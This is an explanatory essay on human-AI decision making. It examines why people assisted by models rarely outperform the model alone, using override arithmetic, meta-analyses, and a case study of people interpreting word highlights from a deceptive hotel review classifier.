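# Why human-AI teams struggle to use the counterintuitive patterns that AI finds in hard prediction tasks

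## The claim and the terms it depends on

A defendant released before trial in the United States must avoid rearrest and return for the hearing. Researchers have trained models on past records to predict who will do both. In one model, a violent crime charge counted towards the prediction that a defendant would comply. A student who saw this in a pilot study for Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) thought the charge should count against that prediction.

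The student had run into a central problem in research on human-AI decision making, the study of how people decide when they have a model's prediction in front of them. On some tasks models predict much better than people do, perhaps partly because they can learn patterns that people do not know, do not believe or cannot apply. People helped by such a model usually do better than people working alone but worse than the model alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the difficulty people have in taking in and using the patterns.

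### Complementary performance

A human-AI team achieves complementary performance when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) expresses this as L(team) < min{L(person), L(model)}, where L is the error over one set of cases. The standard is relative, so an inaccurate team can meet it if the person and the model are each less accurate alone. Checking it requires the true answers, which aren't available when the team makes its decision.

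*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses one result that shows complementary performance and one that does not. In both tasks, the participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and had a model that was right 73% of the time. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, which was better than either people or the model did alone. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model. The model helped them considerably, but they would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting all its answers.

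The hotel result is typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of these experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models. It also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4, which is itself now an old model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for the model alone.

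### Discovery tasks and emulation tasks

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) separates two modes of using a model, emulating and discovering, which differ in where the right answer comes from. In an emulation task, human judgment defines the right answer. The standard example is naming the object in a photograph, where people supply the labels, the model learns to reproduce them, and human performance counts as the upper bound. In a discovery task, the answer depends on events independent of human judgment, such as whether a defendant is rearrested or a patient's blood oxygen drops. Detecting fake hotel reviews is also a discovery task, because the answer depends on whether the reviewer actually stayed at the hotel. People do little better than chance at spotting deception, according to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), so researchers cannot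 get the true labels by asking them.

Lai and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as ends of a continuum, since a model that emulates experts can make discoveries for novices. The bird task probably belongs somewhere in the middle, because someone who knows birds can identify them, but the participants were wrong about one photograph in five. Complementary performance loses its meaning at the far emulation end, because people as a group are right by definition and a model can only correct individuals' mistakes.

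### What the person sees and does

A cue, or feature, is one piece of the input that can bear on the answer, such as a defendant's age or the word "Chicago" in a hotel review. The predicted label is the model's answer for one case as shown to the person, such as "deceptive" or "will violate". An explanation is information about how the model reached that answer. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) highlighted the ten words in a review that carried the most weight. Liu and colleagues coloured each of a defendant's seven cues to show which way it pushed the prediction.

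An override is a final decision that differs from the predicted label. One student in the pilot saw that a drug charge counted towards "will violate", considered such a charge minor, and overrode the model by choosing "will not violate". The student was acting on a prior belief, which is a person's existing view of which cues matter and in which direction. Many papers call this intuition. A counterintuitive pattern is a relation between cues and outcome that holds in the data but people do not expect, or expect to run the other way.

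### The argument in steps

Liu and colleagues start from a regularity in earlier studies and reason towards a cause:

1. On hard prediction tasks the team nearly always lands between the person and the model. The model alone must therefore be better than the person alone.
2. The tasks on which people need a model's help are typically discovery tasks.
3. In a discovery task people are far from perfect, and the labels come from events and not from human judges.
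4. A model trained on such labels can find patterns that are far from obvious to people, some of them counterintuitive.
5. People find these patterns hard to digest and to use when they decide together with the model.
6. Complementary performance is therefore difficult to reach.

The difficulty of the patterns is not enough to support the conclusion, because a person who understood none of them could accept every predicted label and match the model exactly. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about someone with no intuitions about a task, whose best course is to follow the model. A team does worse than the model only if people override correct labels, and fails to beat it only if they miss too many wrong ones. Difficulty understanding the patterns could plausibly cause both errors. Someone who distrusts a sound pattern will reject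 correct predictions, and someone who cannot tell sound patterns from accidental ones has little to go on when looking for wrong predictions. Both of these claims about behaviour need their own evidence.

Liu and colleagues (2021) provide little evidence for the argument, which they offer in their literature review to explain results that others had already published. Their main experiment varied whether a case resembled the training data and whether participants could interact with the explanation. It did not compare counterintuitive patterns with familiar ones. Their direct evidence about the patterns comes from what some of the 15 pilot participants said while thinking aloud.

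The idea is older and was hopeful at first. Lai and Tan wrote in 2019 that on tasks such as bail decisions, machines can sometimes identify patterns that are "unsalient, unknown, or counterintuitive" to humans. These are different obstacles, since people may overlook a pattern, may never have encountered it, or may expect its opposite. Lai and Tan suggested that people could learn such patterns from a model if someone could make them clear. A year later, Lai and colleagues used the same patterns to understand why explanations had helped so little, and by 2021 the patterns had become the reason given for teams performing worse than models.

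### Four ways a pattern can fail to reach the decision

"Hard to digest" covers several different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the person cannot interpret the pattern. In the data that Lai and colleagues used, the word "Chicago" in a review of a Chicago hotel is a sign of deception. They suggest that people who imagine a stay name the city, while real guests name specific places. A reader who sees only the highlighted word cannot infer that reason. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of an alien who sorts news by topic without knowing any human language. Highlighting "basketball" shows the alien that the model associates the word with sport, but not whether that association is sensible.

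With the violent charge, however, the student understood what the colours meant but did not believe it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing a serious charge may restrain themselves because the consequences would be severe, but participants seemed to struggle to work out this explanation themselves. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants were more likely to agree with a predicted label when its explanation fitted their intuitions. Evidence that the pattern holds, or a reason why it should, might persuade someone who doubts it.

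Evidence will not help when a person understands a pattern and accepts that it holds but will not act on it. The clearest example is race, which was among the three cues most strongly correlated with reoffending in one of the two recidivism datasets that Liu and colleagues used. They write that a model in actual use should leave it out. Chen and colleagues treat the objection to using race as a judgment about relevance, which makes a prediction based on race seem more likely to be wrong. But many people would object to using race even if the prediction were right.

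The last problem is weighing cues together, which can be hard even when everyone finds each cue reasonable. The models in the 2021 study were linear, meaning that they gave each cue a weight and added up the weighted cues to decide the label. A cue that points firmly towards "will violate" can therefore be outweighed by several weaker ones that point the other way. One student had learned from earlier examples that a previous failure to appear in court and a drug charge went with violation, and then judged a new defendant by those two cues, against the model. The student understood and believed what the model showed about each cue, but could not weigh it with everything else. Lai and colleagues suspected a similar problem in detecting deceptive reviews, where people who had studied a tutorial reached only about 60% accuracy without live help, compared with more than 85% for the models. They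 thought the patterns might be too complicated to apply unaided.

Of these problems, only disbelief involves a pattern that is counterintuitive in the strongest sense, meaning that people expect the opposite. The claim about counterintuitive patterns is therefore often a broader claim about patterns that people cannot use, and evidence for one of these problems is not necessarily evidence for the others.

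### The rival account

A simpler explanation is that the model predicts much better than the person, so most of the person's overrides are mistakes, whatever the patterns are.

If a model is right in 75 of 100 cases with two possible answers, a person who overrides it at random will turn a right answer into a wrong one three times out of four. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI system's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 68% of their overrides were mistakes, compared with the 75% expected from random overriding. They had some ability to identify wrong advice, but far too little to offset the correct advice they rejected, and their final accuracy was about 64%, below the AI's 75%.

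The pooled results fit this account well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams fell short of the model alone by 0.54 when the model was the better partner, but beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was better. They propose that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Explanations from the model made no significant difference. The modelling in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise suggests that when the AI is more accurate, a person does better by accepting more of its advice.

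Theory only partly supports the rival account. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues that complementary performance is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type of case. But a model that is better on average can still be worse on some types. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), people estimating house prices saw a photograph of each house, which the AI model did not have, and the team was more accurate than either partner alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows that complementarity depends on whether overrides are right more often than wrong. A large gap in accuracy makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that they will be.

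The two accounts are hard to distinguish because discovery tasks tend to be the ones where the model is far ahead. The best-known exception is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which observed complementary performance with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Liu and colleagues reply that one of the tasks, judging whether a review is favourable, is close to emulation, so the success may be due to either the small gap in accuracy or the familiar patterns.

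Both accounts could also be true. Unfamiliar patterns might determine which predictions people reject, and the gap in accuracy might determine how much accuracy the team loses by rejecting them. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would hold the model's accuracy fixed and compare cases where its reasons agree with people's beliefs to cases where they do not. Mistaken overrides should be more common in the second group if the patterns matter, and equally common in both if only the gap matters.

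A third possibility is that most experiments give people no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled results. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31. When they had both, teams did better by an estimated 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. None of the 74 studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the few that provided it may explain the difference.

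## When a person's override improves on the model

In a task with two possible answers, a person who rejects the model's label has to choose the other one. Every override therefore either corrects a mistake or creates one. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the rate at which people follow the model when it is right, and w the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. The team gets a case right when the person accepts a right label, which happens in a·c of all cases, or overrides a wrong one, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − w) of them. Its accuracy is the sum:

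team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w)

A person who accepts every label has c = w = 1, so the team's accuracy is simply a. To beat the model, the person must correct more labels than they spoil:

(1 − a)(1 − w) > a(1 − c)

The left side is the share of all cases with a correct override and the right side is the share with a mistaken one, so more than half of all overrides must be correct. If the person makes at least some mistaken overrides, the condition can also take this form:

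(1 − w)/(1 − c) > a/(1 − a)

The left side now measures how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong label than a correct one. The right side is the number of correct labels for every wrong one, which is the break-even ratio. This ratio rises steeply as models improve, because there are fewer wrong labels to fix and more correct ones to override by mistake.

| Model's accuracy | Break-even ratio | Share of right labels at which a person who overrides 60% of wrong ones breaks even |
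|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 60% |
| 68.9% | 2.2 | 27% |
| 87% | 6.7 | 9% |
| 95% | 19 | 3% |

In an invented example, a model labels 100 cases and gets 87 right. A person overrides 20 of the labels, 8 of the 13 wrong ones and 12 of the 87 right ones. This person is good at spotting mistakes, since they reject 62% of the wrong labels and only 14% of the right ones, a ratio of about 4.5. But the ratio needed to break even is 87/13, or about 6.7. The team gets 75 + 8 = 83 cases right, four fewer than the model alone. To improve on the model with the same eight corrections, the person could have overridden at most seven right labels.

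If the same person worked with a model that gets only 69 cases right, then at the same rates they would correct about 19 of the 31 wrong labels and spoil about 10 of the 69 right ones. The team would get about 79 right, ten more than the model. If the person scores below 79 alone, this is complementary performance. The team with the better model is still more accurate, at 83, even though the person lowers that model's accuracy. Someone who wants the most cases right would therefore choose the better model.

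The effect of overrides on a team's accuracy depends on which of the model's labels people reject, not just how often they reject them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The team could be right in every case, if the person rejects only the incorrect labels, or in just a third of cases, if every label the person rejects is correct.

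The formula overstates the benefit of overrides in tasks with more than two possible answers, because a person can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. It also covers only one of the two requirements for complementary performance. When the person is more accurate than the model, the team must also outperform the person, so the model's advice must lead people to abandon more wrong answers than right ones. Campagner and colleagues call the formula's requirement Human Correction and the second one Algorithmic Correction. They prove that a team achieves complementary performance exactly when it meets both, provided that whenever the person and the model separately reach the same answer, the team keeps it. If the model is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough.

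### How often teams succeed

Campagner and colleagues also counted right and wrong decisions in seven clinical studies. Clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw an AI system's answer, which was simulated in most of the studies, and then made a final decision. In three studies, the team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and between 60% and 74% of overrides were correct. In the other four, the team did worse than the AI, and between 37% and 49% of overrides were correct.

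The split between the studies at one half follows from arithmetic, but the counts also show where teams lost accuracy. In the studies of knee scans and ulcerative colitis severity, the AI was right 80% of the time, so to break even, people had to override its wrong answers at about four times the rate they overrode its right ones. The radiologists reading knee scans overrode 66% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the team did worse than the AI alone. The clinicians judging colitis overrode 63% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones, and the team did better than the AI alone. Both groups caught about the same share of the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists fell short because they rejected twice as large a share of its correct answers.

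Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That explanation doesn't fit the knee scans, where the radiologists often corrected the AI. One would expect people who disbelieve a sound pattern to reject correct advice, but the counts don't show why the radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were also less accurate alone (76%) than the clinicians judging colitis (83%).

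Few experiments report overrides in this detail, so the broader evidence comes from comparing overall scores. For their 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept only those that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers yielded 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement the override formula describes.

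The average shortfall of 0.23 against the better partner has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of any one of them. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options. Teams beat the better partner by 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but this estimate is based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

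Results depended much more on which partner was better alone. Teams beat both partners when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Even then, they beat people alone by 0.74.

Besides people's better sense of when to trust themselves, this split may reflect the lower break-even ratio that the override formula gives for a weaker model. The bird and hotel tasks help separate the two explanations. The model was equally accurate in both, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 in both, yet the team beat the model on birds and lost to it on hotel reviews. That difference must therefore come from how well people could tell the model's right labels from its wrong ones.

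*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. That interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown, but better models have evidently not removed it.

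The second result is less secure than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and researchers who run that test may study different tasks from those who don't. Checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage. Teams also compared more favorably with the stronger partner working alone when people and AI divided the work, which differs from letting a person overrule a finished answer.

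### When people and the model are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had tested teams under conditions that made success unlikely. They listed eight studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the model alone outperformed the team in all eight. In one study, on predicting income, participants scored 65% alone, the model 75% and the team 73%. Bansal and colleagues argued that when a model is this far ahead, people may be more likely to make all the same mistakes it does, which would leave them unable to correct any.

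They tested the idea by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, judged whether book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and on 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. On the review tasks, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

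Human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. For beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's label and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for participants without help. Explanations did not improve the score further, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a later experiment with LSAT questions, however, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model led to the most agreement with correct answers and the most recovery from wrong ones.

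At 84% accuracy, the break-even ratio for the beer reviews is 5.3, about twice the ratio for the hotel reviews on which people failed. Participants still exceeded it because they could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. Comparable accuracy may therefore matter mainly as a sign that people can judge the cases for themselves.

The choice of cases probably also helped. Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews with unambiguous sentiment, so that each would have a clear right answer. A careful reader could therefore get right any review that the AI got wrong. Their result shows that people can improve on a model about as accurate as they are when they can see its mistakes. They would not necessarily improve on an equally accurate model of recidivism, whose mistakes may look no different from its correct predictions.

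### Mistakes that people and models share

Two partners of equal accuracy have little to offer each other if they fail on the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap by how often both are wrong, compared with how often they would be if their errors were independent:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

If the two accuracies stay the same, a higher value leaves the person fewer of the model's mistakes to correct.

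The overlap was considerable in a test across many kinds of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual knowledge, reasoning about long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people without special expertise and the model GPT-5-mini answered separately, and a rule then used their confidence to choose between the two answers. Xu and colleagues left out one source, on which the model was almost always right. On the remaining 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the model's answer 68.9% and the combined answer 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance.

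The model was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. That leaves roughly 22% of questions on which both were wrong, compared with about 16% if their errors had been independent. These shared mistakes reduced the possible gain from combining the answers. The rule captured almost none of the remaining gain, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

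Sometimes the errors of people and models overlap less. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined clinicians and AI models were more accurate than groups of only clinicians or only models, because the two made different errors that cancelled out.

A person using a new model seldom knows how its errors relate to their own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when such a person can be sure of benefiting from its predictions. If the person knew exactly how the predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the person can still be sure of a benefit if the predictions have a certain minimum correlation with the truth and the model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated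 with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more informative model or a less accurate person, and the required difference grows with the correlation between the errors.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of recent language models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They tried several prompts meant to make a model err differently from people, but only a request for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments reversed the correlation. Their standard is easier to meet than complementary performance, since it requires only that the person do better with the model than alone.

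Knowing how confident each partner is does not solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and a model who are both perfectly calibrated, so events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer either practically always follows the same partner or, in some situations, does worse than the less accurate partner. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following the more confident partner.

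A person can be well calibrated across all cases but overconfident in the cases where the model disagrees. Suppose a person is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, and 95 of them are right. The model might disagree with only the five wrong answers, and the person would still be 95% sure of each. A counterintuitive pattern could easily cause this if the person's belief about a cue is right in most cases and the model departs from it only in the cases where the belief is wrong.

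The one exception Peng and colleagues allow is that a partner who is calibrated and completely certain can safely overrule the other. A person could therefore leave most decisions to the model and step in only for obvious errors. For any other disagreement, the team needs to know who tends to be right, which it can learn only from cases with known outcomes.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, look at overlap in information instead of overlap in errors. They define it as λ, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. An ideal decision-maker would separate what is new in the AI's prediction from what they already knew. The person in their model treats the whole prediction as independent evidence, and so counts the shared cues twice. Complementary performance is then possible only if

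λ < 1/2 + τH / (2(τ0 + τH))

where τH is the precision of the person's own information and τ0 the precision of the estimate they would make with no cues at all. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so higher values mean smaller errors. If the two are equal, the limit is 75%.

Even below that limit, the team beats both partners only if the AI is neither too weak nor too strong. When the same two values are equal and the overlap is 45%, the team beats both until the AI's information is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's. When the overlap is 67%, it does so only while the AI's information is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that teams do best when the partners are similarly accurate. Above the upper limit, the AI does better alone because what the person adds no longer makes up for the double counting.

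Amin and colleagues also imply that, to beat the AI, a person needs some information it lacks. In many experiments on discovery tasks, both partners see the same cues, so the person can contribute only background knowledge or a better reading of the case. The person in their model also makes only one kind of error, which is to count some evidence twice. The student made a different error with the violent crime charge, mistaking the direction in which the cue pointed. A person who makes both errors would have a harder time beating the AI than these limits suggest.

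## Deceptive reviews: highlighted words that people cannot interpret

People's ideas of what a fake hotel review looks like are almost no help with the reviews that Lai and Tan used for their 2019 experiment. People spot the fakes about as well as a coin toss would, while a model that only counts words is right almost nine times out of ten. The model relies on words such as "Chicago", "my" and "on", and Lai and Tan tested whether seeing these words would help people decide better.

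### Where the reviews came from

Ott, Choi and colleagues began the collection in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They needed reviews they knew were fake, so they paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to write one. Each worker saw the name and website of a Chicago hotel and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, favourable review written as if by a guest.

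The 400 genuine reviews were five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels. Ott and colleagues could not check that the reviewers had stayed there. They reduced the risk of including fakes by choosing the hotels with the most reviews, which have little to gain from one more fake, and by dropping reviews from first-time reviewers. They also chose genuine reviews of about the same length as the fakes.

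Ott, Cardie and Hancock added a negative half to the dataset in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2013), with 400 invented reviews and 400 genuine ones. The genuine negative reviews came from six travel and review sites, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021). The full dataset has 800 of each kind.

Ott and colleagues had three students judge 160 of the positive reviews, and the students got 62%, 57% and 53% right. Only the best student did significantly better than chance. All three leaned towards calling reviews genuine, a tendency that psychologists call truth bias, and one caught just 19% of the fakes. Correcting for this bias did not make the judgments much more accurate. When Ott and colleagues counted a review as deceptive if any of the students had called it deceptive, the verdicts split almost evenly between genuine and deceptive,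 but only 61% were right.

### How a linear classifier weighs words

The model was a linear support vector machine. Its cues are the words in a review, and like other linear models it adds up their weights:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is the number of times a word occurs, scaled so that long reviews don't get larger scores just for being long. Each w is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. A positive score means "genuine" and a negative score means "deceptive". Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the two groups of reviews. In its simplest form, the model ignores word order, so it can't capture what a sentence means.

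Ott and colleagues' model was right 88.4% of the time when it used only single words. Adding word pairs and 80 psychological categories that researchers had used to study lying raised this to 89.8%. The categories alone reached only 76.8%, so much of the model's advantage came from particular words rather than general signs of deception. Ott and colleagues always tested the model on four hotels that were absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising details of individual hotels. However, all 20 hotels were in Chicago.

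The words that counted most towards "genuine" included "on", "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". "Chicago" counted most towards "deceptive", followed by "my", and the list also included "luxury", "business", "vacation", "I" and "husband". Real guests wrote about the room and where things were, while the paid workers wrote more about the circumstances of the stay, such as who came along and why. Ott and colleagues connect this difference with earlier evidence that liars find it hard to make up spatial detail.

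Most readers would probably accept that an invented review is short on physical detail once someone pointed it out. Readers who know the earlier research on lying would find "I" and "my" harder to accept as signs of a fake, because that research found that liars use these words less, perhaps to distance themselves from what they are saying. Ott and colleagues found that fake reviews used them more, and speculate that the workers kept mentioning themselves to make their presence at the hotel more believable. Few readers are likely to have any expectation about "Chicago".

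### Why "Chicago" is a sign of deception

Ott and colleagues print an invented review of the James Chicago Hotel that shows the pattern well. It names the city three times and mentions a husband, an anniversary and a love of shopping, but describes the rooms only as beautiful. This fits Lai and colleagues' suggestion that people who imagine a stay fall back on the city's name. The genuine review beside it is hardly more specific, mentioning modern rooms and a perfect location, but it never names Chicago.

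The way Ott and colleagues made the dataset suggests another explanation. The workers were assigned a hotel by name, while TripAdvisor's users were writing for readers who had already found the hotel's page. "Chicago" might therefore be a sign that someone is writing on assignment, whether or not they are lying. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations using these reviews, because all the paid writers were inventing their stays and all the TripAdvisor users were presumably honest.

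Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, separated the two explanations using smartphone reviews. They paid phone owners to write honest and dishonest reviews of phones they had owned, paid other people to invent reviews of phones they had never owned, and collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers. When two sets of reviews differed only in honesty, a classifier told them apart 60% of the time if they were positive and 70% if they were negative. Its accuracy rose to 66–74% when the dishonest writers had also never owned the phone. Accuracy was 84–87% when the dishonest reviews came from paid owners and the honest ones from Amazon.

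Accuracy reached 88% when both differences were present, as they are in the hotel reviews. That is very close to the accuracy Ott and colleagues reported, although the products differ and the match may be a coincidence.

The classifier also distinguished Amazon reviews from honest paid reviews about as well as from dishonest ones. Even when telling the truth, the paid writers used "smartphone" more often than Amazon's customers did. "Chicago" could easily be another sign of paid writing rather than of lying. Soldner and colleagues admit that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, which would blur the comparison. But they describe an earlier experiment, partly on hotels, in which a classifier did no better than chance at telling honest reviews from lies about places and products the writers knew.

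A linear model of this kind would have trouble applying the pattern to hotels in other cities. It has a weight for "Chicago" but cannot represent the habit of naming the city, so it would have to learn a separate weight for "Boston" to use the pattern there. A hotel employee who knew the building could also write a fake review that included all the details about floors and bathrooms that the paid workers left out. These limits didn't affect the participants in the experiments by Lai and Tan, because the reviews they judged came from the same collection as the training data, so the patterns still held and following the model helped.

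### What participants did with the highlights

Lai and Tan trained a linear support vector machine on 80% of the reviews. It classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk for each version of the task. Each person practised on three reviews with the answers revealed, judged 20 of the test reviews, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. Every test review received five judgments in each version, so people and the model were tested on the same reviews.

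Some participants saw explanations without the predicted label. One version used a single colour to highlight the ten words with the most weight, and another used a heatmap, with darker shades for words with more weight. Neither showed whether a word suggested a genuine or a deceptive review, since that would have given away the label. A third version showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

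People without help were right 51.1% of the time. Both kinds of highlighting raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, while the similar reviews made no clear difference. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain came from the practice reviews. One fake practice review was full of "my", and a participant reported looking for "my" and "I" from then on.

The larger gains came when participants saw the predicted label:

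| What participants saw with each review | Accuracy | Points below the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% | 35.9 |
| Predicted label | 61.9% | 25.1 |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 17.3 |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% | 14.5 |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 12.4 |

When people see the model's label, the last column is the share of all cases in which they wrongly overrode it minus the share in which they correctly overrode it. With the label alone, people must therefore have wrongly rejected the model's answer in at least a quarter of all cases, even though they were barely more accurate than chance without it.

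The highlights were little help by themselves, because a reader learns almost nothing from knowing only which words matter. In one review that Lai and colleagues used in 2020, the ten most heavily weighted words were "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will", which pointed to deception, and "on", "that" and "very", which pointed to a genuine review. In that later study, highlights in a single colour made no measurable difference even after a tutorial, but colours that showed each word's direction did.

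People can know which way a highlighted word points without knowing why. Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students, most of them computer scientists, to think aloud as they worked. All 12 who studied example reviews were confused about why the words pointed the way they did, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One recited that "I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive" and complained that the list had no "rhyme or reason". Another judged reviews by their length, reasoning that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines. Length was of little use, however, because Ott and colleagues had matched the lengths of their genuine reviews to those of the fakes.

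### Persuasion without understanding

Adding the heatmap to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points. To check whether people had learned something from the heatmap, Lai and Tan showed another group the label with a heatmap over randomly chosen words. This group followed the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw the label alone. People who saw the real heatmap followed the model in 78.7% of cases.

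Part of the heatmap's effect therefore came from the mere presence of something that looked like an explanation. Lai and Tan attribute the other five points to useful information that people found in the real weights. That is possible, but the real heatmap may also have been more convincing without being more informative. "Luxury" and "husband" look more like reasons than randomly chosen words do, whether the label is right or wrong.

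In the same experiments, Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was 70%, 60% or even 50% accurate, without changing its predictions. People followed the model more when given any of these figures than when given none. A model with 50% accuracy is useless in this task, so people were evidently not responding to what the number meant. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being correct "5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about ten points, to roughly where it had been without any figure.

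More agreement would have raised accuracy here even if people had understood nothing. If they accept a share t of the model's labels, and accept right and wrong labels equally often, their accuracy with a model that is 87% accurate is 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t), or 0.13 + 0.74t. Raising agreement by ten percentage points then raises accuracy by 7.4 points. To find out whether the heatmap improved people's judgment, we need to know which labels they rejected.

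### How many overrides were right

The override formula can recover this from the two averages for the group that saw the label and the real heatmap. What follows is a calculation from the figures that Lai and Tan report. As before, c is the share of right labels that people accepted and w the share of wrong labels that they accepted. The model was right in 87% of cases, so:

accuracy: 0.87c + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725

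agreement: 0.87c + 0.13w = 0.787

Adding the two equations removes w and leaves 1.74c + 0.13 = 1.512, so c is about 0.79. Subtracting the accuracy equation from the agreement equation removes c and leaves 0.26w − 0.13 = 0.062, so w is about 0.74.

People accepted about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. Over the group's 1,600 judgments, they overrode the model about 340 times. About 54 of these overrides corrected a mistake and the other 286 or so created one, so only about 16% were right. If people had overridden the same number of labels at random, 13% of their overrides would have been right and their accuracy would have been 71.2% instead of 72.5%, so choosing which labels to reject raised their accuracy by just over one percentage point.

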